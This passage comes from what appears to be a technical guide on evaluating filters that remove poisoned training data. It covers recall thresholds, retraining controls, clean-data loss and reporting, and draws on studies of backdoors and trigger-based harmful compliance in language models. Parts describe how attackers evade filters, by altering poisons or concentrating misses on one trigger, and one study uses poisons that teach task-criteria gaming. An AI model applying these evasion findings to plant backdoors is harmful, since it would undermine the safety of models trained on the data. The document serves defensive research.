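The published percentages fit a total of 900 poisons, which would mean that CLIPScore missed 57 and VDC missed 56. Yet CLIPScore cut attack success by 46 points while VDC had no effect, a difference that nobody could have predicted from recall. Differences in the potency of the missed poisons may not fully explain this, because VDC also discarded almost a third of the clean data and results vary between training runs.

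### How much recall is enough

Suppose an attacker plants *N* poisons and the attack fails if no more than *L* of them remain. The filter then needs:

recall ≥ 1 − *L*/*N*

In the pretraining experiments described earlier, the attack failed with 100 poisoned documents and worked with 250, so 100 is a reasonable first value for *L*. The table also shows a stricter limit of 10.

| Poisons planted | Recall needed if 100 can remain | Recall needed if 10 can remain |
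|---|---|---|
| 250 | 60% | 96% |
| 1,000 | 90% | 99% |
| 10,000 | 99% | 99.9% |

An attacker can therefore defeat a fixed-recall filter by planting more poisons. A filter that catches 95% of poisons would miss 50 out of 1,000, but 500 out of 10,000.

The limit of 100 comes from a single attack that made models write gibberish, and it would be far too generous for some other attacks. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned a Llama model on 1,000 examples, including 100 poisons, and the model complied with 96% of harmful requests that contained the trigger. As mentioned earlier, as few as 20 poisons were enough on GPT-3.5-turbo. The stricter limit is a better starting point for fine-tuning data, though even ten poisons give 11% attack success in the first table.

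The calculation also assumes that the filter misses poisons at random. Even then, if a filter catches each of 1,000 poisons with 90% probability, more than 100 will remain almost half the time. For a 95% chance of leaving no more than 100, the filter would need a recall of about 91.5%.

Misses that fall mainly on one backdoor are a bigger problem. Suppose the 1,000 poisons create four backdoors, with 250 poisons each, and the filter has an overall recall of 75%. If it misses poisons evenly, about 62 remain for each backdoor, which is below the limit of 100, so all four fail. But it could instead catch every poison for three of the backdoors and none for the fourth, which would then work as well as before.

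Something similar happened in one of Li and colleagues' mixtures of four attacks, where TraceGuard caught 85.5% of all the poisons but none of the BadCLIP++ poisons. The evaluator should therefore apply the calculation to each trigger separately.

### Which models to train

For a full test, the evaluator trains models on six versions of the data:

| Training data | What the attack success rate shows |
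|---|---|
| Unfiltered | How well the attack works without a defence |
| Filtered | Residual attack success |
| Without the same number of examples, chosen at random | The effect of simply having less data |
| Without the poisons that the filter caught, but with all the clean data | The effect of the missed poisons |
| Without any of the poisons | The result of a perfect filter |
| Never poisoned | How often the behaviour occurs anyway |

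The last two are the same if the attacker only added examples. If the attacker altered existing ones, as in PoisonBench, the never-poisoned version contains the originals.

The effect of the missed poisons is the attack success rate after removing only the caught poisons, minus the rate after a perfect filter, which removes every poison and no clean data. The actual filter also discards some clean data. Its attack success rate minus the rate after removing only the caught poisons shows whether losing that clean data made the attack stronger or weaker.

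One more version would show whether the filter misses the most potent poisons. The evaluator removes as many poisons as the filter caught, but chooses them at random. If the attack then works less well than when the caught poisons are removed, the missed poisons are more potent than average.

All the models should be trained with the developer's real settings, including data order. When Souly and colleagues lowered the learning rate steadily during fine-tuning, poisons placed at the end of the data had much less effect than poisons spread throughout.

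Each version needs several training runs. In Li and colleagues' three runs, the image-text attack Text-Guided Backdoor succeeded 34.4% of the time on average without a filter, with a standard deviation of 12.5 points. After matched random removal, the average was 28.4%, with a standard deviation of 22.4 points. A single run could easily have made random removal look like a useful defence.

The number of test prompts matters too. If an attack fails on all of 50 independent prompts, its true success rate could still be as high as 6%. With 300 prompts the upper bound is 1%.

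Running all six versions three times means training 18 models for each attack. Draganov and colleagues, who put the cost of their experiments at several thousand dollars, instead trained one model for each combination of four language models and four subjects. This covers more conditions for the same money. Averages over the 16 combinations are fairly reliable, but a difference within any one of them may be due to chance.

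### TraceGuard's results

Li and colleagues made most of these comparisons for at least some of their 19 attack set-ups. TraceGuard had an average recall of 98.4% and a false-positive rate of 5.4%. With it, the residual attack measure was 1% or less in 13 set-ups and 10% or less in 17. Two of those 17 are weak evidence for the filter, because without it the attacks succeeded only 4.4% and 0.02% of the time.

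The remaining two were TokenSwap, at 39.2%, and ToxicTextCLIP, at 94.0%. The next table compares ToxicTextCLIP with BadCLIP++, one of the attacks that TraceGuard stopped.

| Training data | BadCLIP++ | ToxicTextCLIP |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 88.7% | 81.2% |
| Filtered by TraceGuard | 4.2% | 91.7% |
| Without the same number of random examples | 88.8% | 94.4% |
| Without the poisons that TraceGuard caught | 5.6% | 79.0% |
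| Without any of the poisons | 5.6% | 1.55% |

The BadCLIP++ figures are averages over three runs, and the ToxicTextCLIP figures come from one run each. For ToxicTextCLIP, the random removal took only clean examples.

On BadCLIP++, random removal had no effect, so TraceGuard's success came from choosing the right examples. The last two figures are the same because it caught every poison. With a perfect filter, which leaves no poisons in the data, the rate was 5.6%, so the residual 4.2% is no sign that any of the backdoor survived.

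On ToxicTextCLIP, TraceGuard caught 91.3% of the poisons, which would leave about 78 if there were 900. The missed poisons were enough to keep attack success at 79.0%, and removing them as well brought it down to 1.55%. Recall alone would therefore have made the filter look much more effective than it was.

The ToxicTextCLIP figures also offer weak evidence that losing clean data strengthened the attack. Attack success was about 13 points higher with TraceGuard's filtered data than when the researchers removed only the poisons it had caught, and removing random clean examples raised it by 13 points. But TraceGuard discarded only about 4% of the clean data, which hardly changes the share of poisons. The apparent effect is also about as large as the difference between two unfiltered results, since the same attack succeeded 93.1% of the time without a filter in the main comparison, 12 points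 more than in this test. For another attack, MP-Nav, removing random clean examples lowered attack success from 94.3% to 76.0%.

TokenSwap's success rate after filtering varied even more, from 39.2% in the main comparison to 6.3% in the later test with these controls, so reporting either figure alone would have been misleading about the filter.

Comparing results with an unfiltered model is especially important when an attacker tries to evade the filter. Li and colleagues altered the images and wording of the BadCLIP++ poisons to make them harder to detect, and in one version TraceGuard's recall fell to 1%. But these changes also reduced the attack's success rate to only 8.1% without any filter. When they used two alternative wordings for Text-Guided Backdoor, recall fell from 100% to 12.7%, and the attack still succeeded 33.9% of the time without the filter and 16.5% with it.

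### When a filter does little better than random deletion

In the main tests of Phantom Transfer, Draganov and colleagues tried two kinds of filter, one based on word frequency and the other on a language-model judge. Each had a basic version, which used no information about the attack, and an informed one. The informed judge received a full description of the attack and its target, and the informed word-frequency filter compared the dataset with a clean version of it.

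None of the filters caught more than 5.8% of the poisons. The basic word-frequency filter flagged 4.1% to 5.1% of the poisons, depending on the subject, and 3.6% of a clean dataset. The basic judge flagged at most 1.2% of the poisons, even though it removed 7.8% of the clean dataset. Both basic filters had caught every poison in a standard backdoor dataset with an obvious trigger.

The researchers then trained the 16 combinations of model and subject on each version of the data. They measured how often a model named the attacker's subject when asked for its favourite religion, president, historical leader or country.

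| Training data | Average attack success |
|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 51% |
| 10% removed at random | 56% |
| Basic word-frequency filter | 52% |
| Informed word-frequency filter | 53% |
| Basic judge | 53% |
| Informed judge | 48% |
| Never poisoned | 0.25% |

The random removal deleted more examples than the filters did, so it is an inexact but still useful comparison. The informed judge did better than random removal in 14 of the 16 combinations, by eight points on average, so it may have had a slight effect. But it was only three points better than no filter, and attack success was still almost 200 times the rate in models trained on clean data.

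Filters based on representations also failed. Draganov and colleagues tested four of them on GPT-4.1 mini, and attack success after filtering ranged from 30% to 82%.

They also trained a classifier on examples of the actual poisons, which a real developer would not have. It missed 9,346 poisons promoting Stalin and 4,266 promoting the United Kingdom. A model trained on the remaining Stalin set never named Stalin, while one trained on the remaining UK set named the UK 36% of the time. The subjects differ, so this isn't a clean comparison, but here too the number of poisons left was a poor guide to their effect.

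These results apply less directly to a dataset with a few hundred poisons in a million examples, because every example in these datasets was a poison. Removing 5% of them leaves tens of thousands, and the share of poisons stays at 100%. Filters could well have similarly low recall when poisons are rare, at least if they judge each example separately. The attack would probably succeed less often, because it depends on the share of poisons.

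### Attacks that depend on the mix of data

In most of the experiments by Souly and colleagues, the number of poisons mattered much more than their share of the data, but for Phantom Transfer the share mattered more. Draganov and colleagues found that 2,000 poisons in a dataset of 5,000 worked about as well as 4,000 in a dataset of 10,000. Adding enough clean data could weaken the attack.

A filter that discards clean data can make an attack like this more effective. *Homeopathic Learning* cites a study in which poisoning less than about 5% of preference data failed to create a backdoor that worked on all kinds of harmful request. Suppose 4% of a preference dataset is poisoned, and a filter removes 30% of the clean pairs but none of the poisoned ones. The poison rate rises to 5.6%. If the attack's success depends on that rate, the filter could turn a failed attack into a successful one.

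Clean data can also have the opposite effect. *Homeopathic Learning* trained the language model Qwen3-8B on 5,000 of the poisons described earlier, which were meant to make a model answer Michael in German, and on their own they had no effect. When the researchers added 100,000 clean examples of the same task with other names or no name, the model answered Michael in German 72.0% of the time and everyone else in English.

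Longer training doesn't explain this. Training on the 5,000 poisons alone for as many steps as were used for the largest mixture still produced no German, and using 20 times as many poisons without clean data produced at most 4.0%. With the dataset fixed at 30,000 examples, the effect peaked at 58.7% when 30% of the examples were poisons and disappeared when all of them were.

The same thing happened with a more harmful behaviour. The poisons were examples of a model gaming the criteria for a task, all with a system prompt that asked for this. After training on these alone, the model gave misaligned answers to 6.7% of unrelated questions under that prompt, not much more than the untrained model's 4.3%. When poisons were 20% of the data and the rest were clean answers to similar tasks, the figure rose to 15.7%.

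The proposed explanation is that the poisons alone don't show the model what causes the unwanted behaviour. The trigger and the task always appear together, so the model tends to connect the behaviour with the task. Clean examples of the same task without the trigger show that the task isn't the cause. *Homeopathic Learning* expresses this as a simple regression model:

strength of backdoor = 1 / (1 + *c*/*n*ₚ + *c*/(*a* + *q* × *n*꜀))

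Here *n*ₚ is the number of poisons, *n*꜀ is the number of clean examples, and *q* measures, from 0 to 1, how closely the clean task resembles the poisoned one. The constant *a* sets how hard it is for training to link the behaviour to the task, and *c* sets how hard it is to link the behaviour to the trigger. The paper uses *a* = 50 and *c* = 1,500 as an illustration.

With those values and closely matched clean data, 5,000 poisons have a strength of 3% on their own and 76% alongside 100,000 clean examples. A filter that caught 90% of the poisons in that mixture would reduce the strength only to 25%, a third of its original level. The strength would stay close to 76% if the filter discarded half of the clean data but no poisons.

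The researchers present the formula as a simplified hypothesis, and their language-model experiments used only two small models. The type of clean data also matters. When they replaced the matching clean examples with general instruction data, the German backdoor disappeared, but the share of misaligned answers fell only from 15.7% to 9.7%.

An evaluator would not detect either of these effects by counting the caught and missed poisons or by training on a suspect batch alone. If a developer plans to combine that batch with other data, or to replace the samples the filter discards, the evaluator should retrain on the final mixture.

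## Measuring the cost of the clean data discarded

An evaluator can measure the harm from false alarms by how much clean data the filter discards, which data it discards, and how far the model's performance falls after retraining. The amount discarded is the easiest to measure but a poor guide to the other two. Deleting 1% of the clean examples may do no harm, or it may remove most of what the model would have learned about one subject.

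### Why low precision might not matter

In the running example, about 98% of the flagged examples are clean. But if a program deletes them, nobody has to read them, and the developer loses only 1% of the clean data. Large datasets contain many examples from which a model learns much the same thing, so the other 99% may be enough. Developers who collect web text already discard far more on purpose. The DCLM quality classifier described earlier rejected 88.8% of ordinary English pages.

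In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered pretraining data on a large scale, though their aim was to limit what language models learned about biology that could help someone make a weapon, rather than to remove poisons. Their strong filter deleted every document that contained at least two terms from a list of 6,178. It removed 8.42% of documents from the main training stage and 9.36% from a shorter final stage that uses more specialised text.

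Most of the deleted documents were probably harmless. The team also built a more selective filter, which passed the documents flagged by the word list to a trained classifier. At its most lenient setting, this filter removed 0.94% of the documents from the main stage. If the classifier was right, the word list's precision was about 11%.

The model trained on the strongly filtered data still averaged 55.5% on four general benchmarks, compared with 56.1% for the model trained on unfiltered data. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, the score fell from 44.9% to 43.2%. Some MMLU questions are about biology, so part of that drop may be intended.

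Differences this small could also be due to chance. Another model, trained with the same filter in the main stage and a milder one in the final stage, averaged 57.9%, higher than the unfiltered model. Most of that gain came from a seven-point rise on a test of predicting the last word of a passage, and removing biology papers seems unlikely to improve that skill so much. The researchers also trained every model on the same number of tokens, repeating some of the filtered data to replace what was removed, so the comparison measures the effect of changing the data while the amount of training stays constant.

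Fine-tuning datasets are much smaller, so each example may matter more. Zhao and colleagues used the WebQA dataset, with about 3,400 training examples, a tenth of them poisoned. The table averages their results over four attacks, with the clean-data loss calculated from the published recall and F1.

| Filter | Clean data removed | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 41.4% |
| GraCeFul | 0% | 39.7% |
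| GradSentry | 9% | 40.8% |
| CUBE | 21% | 38.2% |

Accuracy was 3.2 points lower with CUBE, which discarded a fifth of the clean data, than with no filter. The lost clean data may not explain the whole drop, because accuracy was also 1.7 points lower with GraCeFul, which removed no clean examples. The poisoned examples seem to contain an ordinary answer followed by a planted link, so deleting them would also remove some useful training data. Chance may also have contributed.

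The fair baseline for utility loss is therefore the perfect filter described earlier. GraCeFul comes fairly close, since it removed almost 90% of the poisoned samples and no clean ones. Compared with GraCeFul, utility was 1.5 points lower with CUBE and no lower with GradSentry.

The objection therefore holds up well for average performance. Losing a random 1% to 5% of a large, varied dataset would probably lower average performance too little to measure.

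### Which examples are lost

A filter doesn't discard clean examples at random, though. It tends to wrongly flag specialist subjects and difficult problems, as well as the hard cases listed earlier, such as rare languages and refusals. These examples often have the fewest substitutes elsewhere in the data.

Suppose a dataset has a million clean examples, 5,000 of them in Welsh, and a filter removes 10,000 clean examples, including 2,500 in Welsh. The filter has removed half of the Welsh examples but only about 0.75% of the rest. Removing 10,000 clean examples at random would have taken about 50 in Welsh. The developer would see an overall loss of 1% in both cases.

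A general benchmark would almost certainly miss the damage. If 0.5% of its questions are in Welsh and accuracy on those falls by 20 points, the overall score falls by 0.1 points.

O'Brien and colleagues read random samples of the documents their filters deleted. The false alarms included a news story about oil prices during the COVID-19 pandemic, a Wikipedia article about a basketball tournament cut short by the pandemic, and a programmer's question about protecting software from reverse engineering. Most of the deleted documents from StackExchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, looked like false alarms. The filter also deleted translation exercises, perhaps because the classifier was trained only on English text. The team did not test whether the model became worse at programming or translation.

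Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, measured uneven removal directly by applying seven filters that developers use on pretraining data to samples of English web pages and counting the mentions of real people each one removed. They grouped the people by gender and by whether they were "Western" or "post-colonial", which covers people from former colonies and some minorities in Western countries. The table shows four of the filters.

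| Filter | Western men | Western women | Post-colonial men | Post-colonial women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| List of banned words | 2.3% | 4.2% | 1.6% | 3.0% |
| Profanity classifier | 0.21% | 0.89% | 0.22% | 0.52% |
| Similarity to Wikipedia | 15.1% | 12.7% | 17.2% | 11.2% |
| Similarity to pages linked from Reddit | 44.6% | 33.1% | 42.6% | 33.4% |

The profanity classifier removed only about 0.3% of all mentions, but it removed mentions of Western women four times as often as mentions of Western men. The two quality filters removed mentions of men more often. A developer therefore can't assume that different filters will be biased in the same direction.

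A large ratio doesn't always mean serious harm. Losing 0.89% of a group's mentions is unlikely to change much by itself, though Stranisci and Hardmeier did not train models to test this. They cite an earlier study in which removing toxic text from pretraining data made models worse at recognising toxicity, a decline that a general benchmark could easily miss.

### When the rare examples are refusals

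Refusals of harmful requests are a particularly important category for a poison filter, because they share their subject matter with attacks that teach a model to comply. *Detecting and Filtering Unsafe Training Data via Data Attribution* (Pan, Shi and colleagues, 2025) included both in its tests. One test mixed 41,573 ordinary conversations with 121 refusals and about 65 poisons, each of which answered a harmful request. The refusals were only 0.3% of the clean data, so a filter that deleted all of them and no other clean data would have a false-positive rate of 0.3%.

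Those refusals seem to have mattered a great deal for one of the two models, Gemma-2-9B. After training on the ordinary conversations alone, it complied with 70% of the harmful test requests. The paper's own filter, DABUF, left at least 74 refusals and about 13 poisons in the mixture, and Gemma trained on that mixture complied with only 15%. Llama-3-8B showed no such benefit, with rates of 0% and 5% respectively. The test had just 20 requests, so only the difference for Gemma is large enough to take seriously.

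Precision and recall again poorly predicted how often the retrained model complied with harmful requests. DABUF and Llama Guard, a model trained to recognise unsafe content, each removed 100 examples from the Llama training data, with a precision of 57% and a recall of 86.4%. But the retrained model complied with 5% of harmful requests after filtering with DABUF, compared with 50% both after filtering with Llama Guard and with no filter.

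The two filters may have missed different poisons, deleted different clean examples, or both. Each filter deleted 43 clean examples, but Pan and colleagues do not report how many in each set were refusals, which would have helped to explain the result.

Another test of filters used a dataset of 10,000 biographies with 150 added examples that linked gender to occupation. Bias was measured as the gap between how often the model correctly identified male and female physicians. One filter compared the meanings of texts, and half of the 100 examples it removed were biased. Removing those 100 examples raised the gap from 0.16 to 0.28 on Llama but lowered it from 0.08 to 0.04 on Gemma.

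Pan and colleagues suggest that the filter deleted examples the model needed to learn the task properly. Fifty clean examples out of 10,000 seems too few to have such a large effect, and they did not test the effect of removing a matched set of examples at random, so the result could also be due to chance.

### What to measure

The evaluator should report the number and share of examples removed from each source and category. This doesn't require knowing which examples are poisons, so a developer can do it on a real dataset. Useful categories include language, subject, length, format and whether the answer is a refusal. In the Welsh example, the removal rate is 50 times the overall rate. That could mean the filter is discarding clean Welsh text or that an attacker has planted many poisons in Welsh, so someone who knows the language should read a sample.

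A filter can delete an entire category of a few dozen examples without changing any of these rates much if the evaluator has grouped that category with a larger one. Sorting the deleted examples by topic, or reading a few hundred of them, can reveal categories that nobody thought to define. O'Brien and colleagues found the problem with pandemic news this way.

A broad benchmark shows whether ordinary performance has fallen, but the categories with the highest removal rates need separate tests. If accuracy on Welsh questions fell from 70% to 50%, a test of 200 Welsh questions would clearly show the drop.

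The evaluator should also give the margin of error. With 1,000 independent questions and an accuracy of around 60%, the 95% margin for the difference between two models is about four percentage points in either direction. Comparing the models' answers question by question usually narrows the margin, but a report of "no significant loss" may still be compatible with a loss the developer would care about.

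A filter that discards refusal examples may make the model comply with more harmful requests, and one that discards harmless examples about sensitive subjects may make it refuse too much. The evaluator needs to test for both, using clearly harmful requests and harmless ones that look similar, such as questions about drug safety. The harmful requests should not contain the attack's trigger, since this test measures the effect of losing clean data.

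Matched random removal, one of the retraining controls in the previous section, shows the effect of having less data. A second version removes as many examples from each category as the filter did, but chooses them at random within the category. The difference between the two results shows the effect of changing the mix of categories.

Suppose a model trained on all the clean data answers 70% of Welsh questions correctly, and the other versions give these results:

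| Clean examples removed | Accuracy on Welsh questions | Further loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | – |
| 10,000 at random | 70% | 0 points, from having less data |
| 10,000, including 2,500 random Welsh examples | 61% | 9 points, from having less Welsh |
| The 10,000 that the filter chose | 55% | 6 points, from losing particular Welsh examples |

Here the filter has done more damage than expected from the number of Welsh examples lost, perhaps because it deleted the hardest or most varied ones. Collecting 2,500 more easy examples might not repair that damage. All four models should be trained without poisons, so that differences in the attack don't affect the comparison.

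### Alternatives to deletion

Human review can recover clean examples that the filter has flagged. In the running example, reading everything flagged would take weeks, but the developer could review just the worst-affected categories. The 2,500 flagged Welsh examples would take about 42 hours at one a minute.

Pan and colleagues used a similar shortcut. Llama Guard reduced more than 40,000 examples to fewer than 200 candidates, which reviewers checked. The program then searched for other examples with a similar influence on the model. The main risk is that reviewers will put poisoned examples back, especially if each one looks like a reasonable answer when read alone.

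Giving flagged examples less weight in training may combine the disadvantages of keeping and deleting them. Suppose each flagged example in the running example gets a tenth of the normal weight. If that makes each caught poison a tenth as effective, the 240 caught poisons would count as 24, and the 10 missed ones would bring the total to 34. The formula that Souly and colleagues fitted to their Llama experiments predicts 79% attack success with 34 poisons in a million examples, compared with 4% for the 10 missed poisons alone.

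A million examples is well outside the range of those experiments, and ten low-weight examples may not affect real training the way one ordinary example does. The calculation still suggests that the weight would have to be very low to stop the attack. At a hundredth of the normal weight, predicted attack success is about 10%, but the clean examples have also lost almost all of their value.

Rewriting keeps the question and replaces the suspicious answer with one from a trusted model. This could weaken a backdoor, because the model being trained would learn from examples where a normal answer follows the trigger. Rewriting 10,000 short answers takes little compute, but it would replace 9,998 clean answers with text that has the trusted model's style and mistakes. Anything harmful the attacker put in the question would also remain.

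O'Brien and colleagues had less success with a different kind of rewriting. They used a language model to fill biology papers with false facts, hoping to suppress dangerous knowledge better than deletion alone would. This brought no convincing improvement, and training on the rewritten papers often raised the filtered models' scores on the questions about dangerous biology. The team suspects the text made the models familiar enough with biology to guess better. Rewritten data therefore needs its own test, even if each new example looks harmless.

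Replacing deleted documents can restore both the amount and the mix of data. In the final training stage with their milder filter, O'Brien and colleagues replaced deleted documents with others that contained listed terms but had been approved by the classifier. This kept the share of scientific text roughly constant, and the resulting model had the best average score on the general benchmarks.

Replacements can bring in new poisons. If they have the same 0.025% poison rate as the original data, 10,238 unfiltered replacements would contain between two and three poisons on average. Filtering them first would leave about 0.1. The risk is much greater if the attacker can influence their source. For a rare language, there may be no further source of replacements.

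### Keeping flagged examples under a different prompt

In some datasets, the unwanted behaviour appears in most of the useful examples, so deleting every example that shows it would leave very little. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues, 2026) studied this problem in six fine-tuning experiments. In one, the model was supposed to learn to answer in French, but 95% of the French answers were also in capital letters. Unwanted behaviours in the other experiments included flattery and dangerous medical advice.

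They used inoculation prompting, which adds an instruction asking for the unwanted behaviour, such as writing in capitals, to the training examples. The developer leaves the instruction out when people use the model. This is meant to make the model connect the capitals with the instruction and the French with the task. The team gives the 5% of examples known to be clean a variety of ordinary prompts instead, and repeats those examples until they make up a quarter of the training.

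The team measured how much of the wanted behaviour each model learned, setting the score of a model trained entirely on clean examples at 100%. A model trained once on only the clean 5% of the data scored 56%. Repeating those examples about 20 times raised the score to 91%, but in the experiment with harmful financial advice, almost half of that model's responses failed a basic validity check. The inoculated model scored 97%.

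Keeping the mixed examples also left more of the unwanted behaviour under prompts that didn't ask for it. On a scale where 100% is the level after ordinary training on mixed examples only, the inoculated model showed 11.5%. The model trained repeatedly on the clean 5% showed 4.6%, though that figure excludes its invalid responses.

The researchers then added sorting errors. A missed example was one with the unwanted behaviour that they treated as clean. A false alarm was a clean example that they gave the inoculation instruction. The table shows how much the unwanted behaviour under ordinary prompts changed from its starting level of 22.4 on a scale of 0 to 100.

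| Error rate | Change from missed examples | Change from false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | +7.3 | −0.7 |
| 25% | +21.4 | −1.5 |
| 50% | +36.5 | −2.3 |

The difference is even larger than it looks, because the two error rates refer to groups of different sizes. At a 5% miss rate, missed examples filled only 60 of about 5,000 places in the training data, and those were about a dozen examples repeated several times. At a 50% false-alarm rate, false alarms filled about 1,875 places but did far less harm.

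This is a good reason to flag generously when flagged examples stay in the training data. It is a weaker reason when the filter deletes them, because the model in this experiment still learned the wanted behaviour from wrongly flagged examples. The researchers also chose the errors at random and kept the sizes of the two groups fixed, whereas a real filter might wrongly flag most of one category.

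Inoculation is risky with poisoned data because the model still shows the unwanted behaviour when the prompt asks for it, so the instruction works much like a new trigger. Replacing half of the unwanted answers under that instruction with clean ones reduced the behaviour by only about half, which gives some support to the rewriting method above. The experiments did not test whether inoculation would break the link between an attacker's trigger and the planted behaviour.

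### Filtering once for many models

The harm from discarding data also depends on who will use what remains. An organisation that publishes a dataset may filter it once for many developers who would each have preferred a different threshold. Minchev, Dimitrov and Konstantinov (2025), in *LARP*, call the resulting loss the price of learner-agnostic prefiltering. They measure it as the average increase in a model's error over its error with the filtering that suits it best.

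The experiments used a set of small images and a table of census data, with random wrong labels on 30% of the examples. The error rate was 1.0% to 2.7% higher, in relative terms, than with filtering chosen for each model. The image classifiers had an accuracy of about 67% with filtering chosen for each model, so a relative increase of 2.2% would raise their error rate from 33% to about 33.7%. The increase was generally larger when the models were more varied, but it hardly depended on dataset size.

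Sharing a filter also saves money. If filtering costs *c* and there are *k* users, filtering once saves them (*k* − 1) × *c* in total. If the average loss per user is *P*, in the same units as *c*, sharing is worthwhile when:

(*k* − 1) × *c* > *k* × *P*

Minchev and colleagues show that if filtering costs at least 1.11 times the average loss, ten users can divide the cost so that nobody is worse off than with a filter of their own.

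Whether this holds for a poison filter depends on how much computing the filter takes. O'Brien and colleagues' filters added less than 1% to the computing used for training, so sharing one would save little, but an influence method that takes months would be well worth sharing. *LARP*'s experiments also used wrong labels rather than planted attacks, and did not include language models.

An average increase in errors across developers can hide uneven losses, just as an average removal rate can. If 99 developers see no increase and one building a Welsh assistant sees errors rise by 20%, the average increase is only 0.2%. A publisher could reduce this problem by releasing removal counts for each category and giving trusted users access to the deleted examples. The Welsh developer could then review them and restore the clean ones.

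## Reporting the results together and reading published ones

A full test of a filter produces about a dozen numbers, but most published tests give only some of them. Anyone choosing between two filters needs all of them, measured at one threshold, because a filter can score well on one measure by scoring badly on another.

### The reporting table

The table below has a row for each number and a column for each of filters A and B from the section on AUROC. Filter A ranks 90% of the poisons above every clean example and scatters the rest, while filter B puts all of them just above the 95th percentile of the clean scores. The evaluator has to fix the threshold before looking at the test labels.

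| | Filter A | Filter B |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | Top of the clean scores | 95th percentile of the clean scores |
| Poisons planted | 250 | 250 |
| Poison rate | 0.025% | 0.025% |
| Recall | 90% | 100% |
| Poisons missed | 25 | 0 |
| False-positive rate | 0% | 5% |
| Clean examples removed | 0 | about 50,000 |
| Precision | 100% | 0.5% |
| Attack success without a filter | needs training | needs training |
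| Attack success after filtering | needs training | needs training |
| Attack success after matched random removal | needs training | needs training |
| Attack success after removing every poison | needs training | needs training |
| Change in task performance, with its margin of error | needs training | needs training |
| Scanning time and hardware | needs timing | needs timing |

Random removal has to delete the same number of examples as the filter it is compared with, so each filter needs its own random baseline. For Filter A, the baseline deletes only 225 examples, which will change almost nothing. For Filter B, it deletes about 50,250 and leaves roughly 237 of the 250 poisons. The scanning time should include the time spent training any model the filter needs before it can score the data.

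A second copy of the table, for a dataset with no poisons, needs only the false-positive rate, the number of examples removed, the change in performance and the time.

### 25 missed poisons or 50,000 lost examples

Filter A looks better on precision and clean-data loss, and Filter B looks better on recall. The detection rows aren't enough to choose between them, because the choice also depends on how 25 poisons affect the model and how useful the 50,000 clean examples were.

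The 25 poisons that Filter A misses would probably do nothing in the pretraining attack that failed with 100 documents, so Filter A would be the obvious choice there. But fine-tuning attacks can need far fewer poisons. The formula that Souly and colleagues fitted to their Llama experiments predicts 63% attack success with 25 poisons in a million examples, compared with 86% for all 250. Filter A would have caught nine-tenths of the poisons but cut attack success by only about a quarter. This extrapolates well beyond those experiments, so the evaluator should retrain the model to check the prediction.

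Attack success after filtering also depends on how many poisons the attacker planted. If the attacker had planted 100, Filter A would have missed about 10, and the same formula predicts 4% attack success.

Filter B removes 50,000 clean examples. The effect of losing them might be too small to measure, or they might include every medical question in the dataset, so the developer should check which ones the filter removes.

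### Plotting attack success against clean data removed

A table for one threshold doesn't show the results at others, so the evaluator can plot residual attack success on the vertical axis against the share of clean examples removed on the horizontal axis. Each point shows the result of training on the data left after filtering at one threshold, preferably averaged over several training runs. Points near the bottom left are best.

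The plot also needs a curve for random removal and a horizontal line for the attack success rate after removing every poison. If the filter's curve stays close to the random one, its scores are little better than chance at choosing what to remove. Once the filter's curve reaches the horizontal line, stricter filtering removes more data without lowering attack success further.

For filters A and B, the fitted formula gives these points:

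| Clean examples removed | Filter A: poisons left | Filter A: predicted attack success | Filter B: poisons left | Filter B: predicted attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 25 | 63% | 250 | 86% |
| 1% | 25 | 62% | 250 | 86% |
| 5% | 24 | 59% | 0 | 0% |
| 20% | 20 | 44% | 0 | 0% |
| 60% | 10 | 5% | 0 | 0% |

The curves cross at 5% clean-data loss. Filter A is the better choice for a developer who can't lose that much clean data, and Filter B is better otherwise. Loosening Filter A's threshold is a poor compromise because the filter would have to delete more than half of the clean data to bring attack success down to 5%.

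Real curves can also turn upwards. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) describes two filters that look for ordinary training examples that weaken a model's safety, not planted poisons. The researchers removed up to 40% of a fine-tuning dataset, trained Llama 3.2 1B on the rest, and measured how often GCG, an automated search for text that makes a model comply with harmful requests, succeeded.

Without a filter, the attack succeeded 38.0% of the time. When a language-model judge removed 10% of the data, the rate fell to 35.0%, but it rose to 39.0% at 20% and 43.0% at 40%. A gradient-based filter did best at 20%, where the rate was 30.3%. The researchers suggest that the judge ran out of harmful examples after about 10% and began to remove ones that supported safety.

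These are averages of three training runs, and the standard error of the unfiltered result was 1.5 points, so the judge's three-point improvement could be due to chance. Still, the judge would have looked harmful if tested only at 40% and slightly useful if tested only at 10%.

### When one cost figure helps

A developer can combine the two kinds of error into a single figure:

expected cost = *C*ₘ × poisons missed + *C*ₗ × clean examples removed

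Here *C*ₘ is the weight given to one missed poison and *C*ₗ the weight given to one lost clean example. Kumar and Sahaym use a similar formula for retrieval filters, with another term for documents that a person has to review. Filter A's total is 25 × *C*ₘ and Filter B's is about 50,000 × *C*ₗ, so Filter B has the lower total if one missed poison is worse than losing about 2,000 clean examples.

The cost ratio, *R* = *C*ₘ / *C*ₗ, can also determine the filter's threshold. Expected cost is lowest when the filter removes every example whose probability of being a poison is at least 1/(1 + *R*), which is about 0.05% when *R* is 2,000.

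The formula is useful when a developer has many filters or thresholds to compare and can state the ratio in advance. But it assumes that every missed poison adds the same cost. An increase from 10 to 25 missed poisons multiplies the calculated cost by 2.5, while predicted attack success rises from 4% to 63%. A better first term is the measured attack success rate multiplied by the cost of a successful attack.

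The choice of filter also depends on how likely an attack is, because Filter B removes about 50,000 clean examples from every dataset of this size, whether or not anyone has poisoned it. If every dataset contains an attack, Filter B is the better choice when a missed poison does more harm than losing about 2,000 clean examples. If only one dataset in 100 contains an attack, that threshold rises to about 200,000.

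Another problem with the threshold rule is that it needs accurate probabilities. Kumar and Sahaym adjusted their scorer's probabilities on sets of documents in which 34% were poisons, then used the scorer where the share ranged from 9% to 75%. In 12 of 26 tests, the best cost-based rule they could build didn't change any decisions. Nearly all the scores were so close to 0 or 1 that any reasonable threshold would have picked the same documents.

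Evaluators usually have to guess the ratio of the harm from missing a poisoned sample to the harm from removing a clean one, so they should report the range of ratios over which each filter does less total harm, and always include the counts of both errors.

### Five published filters

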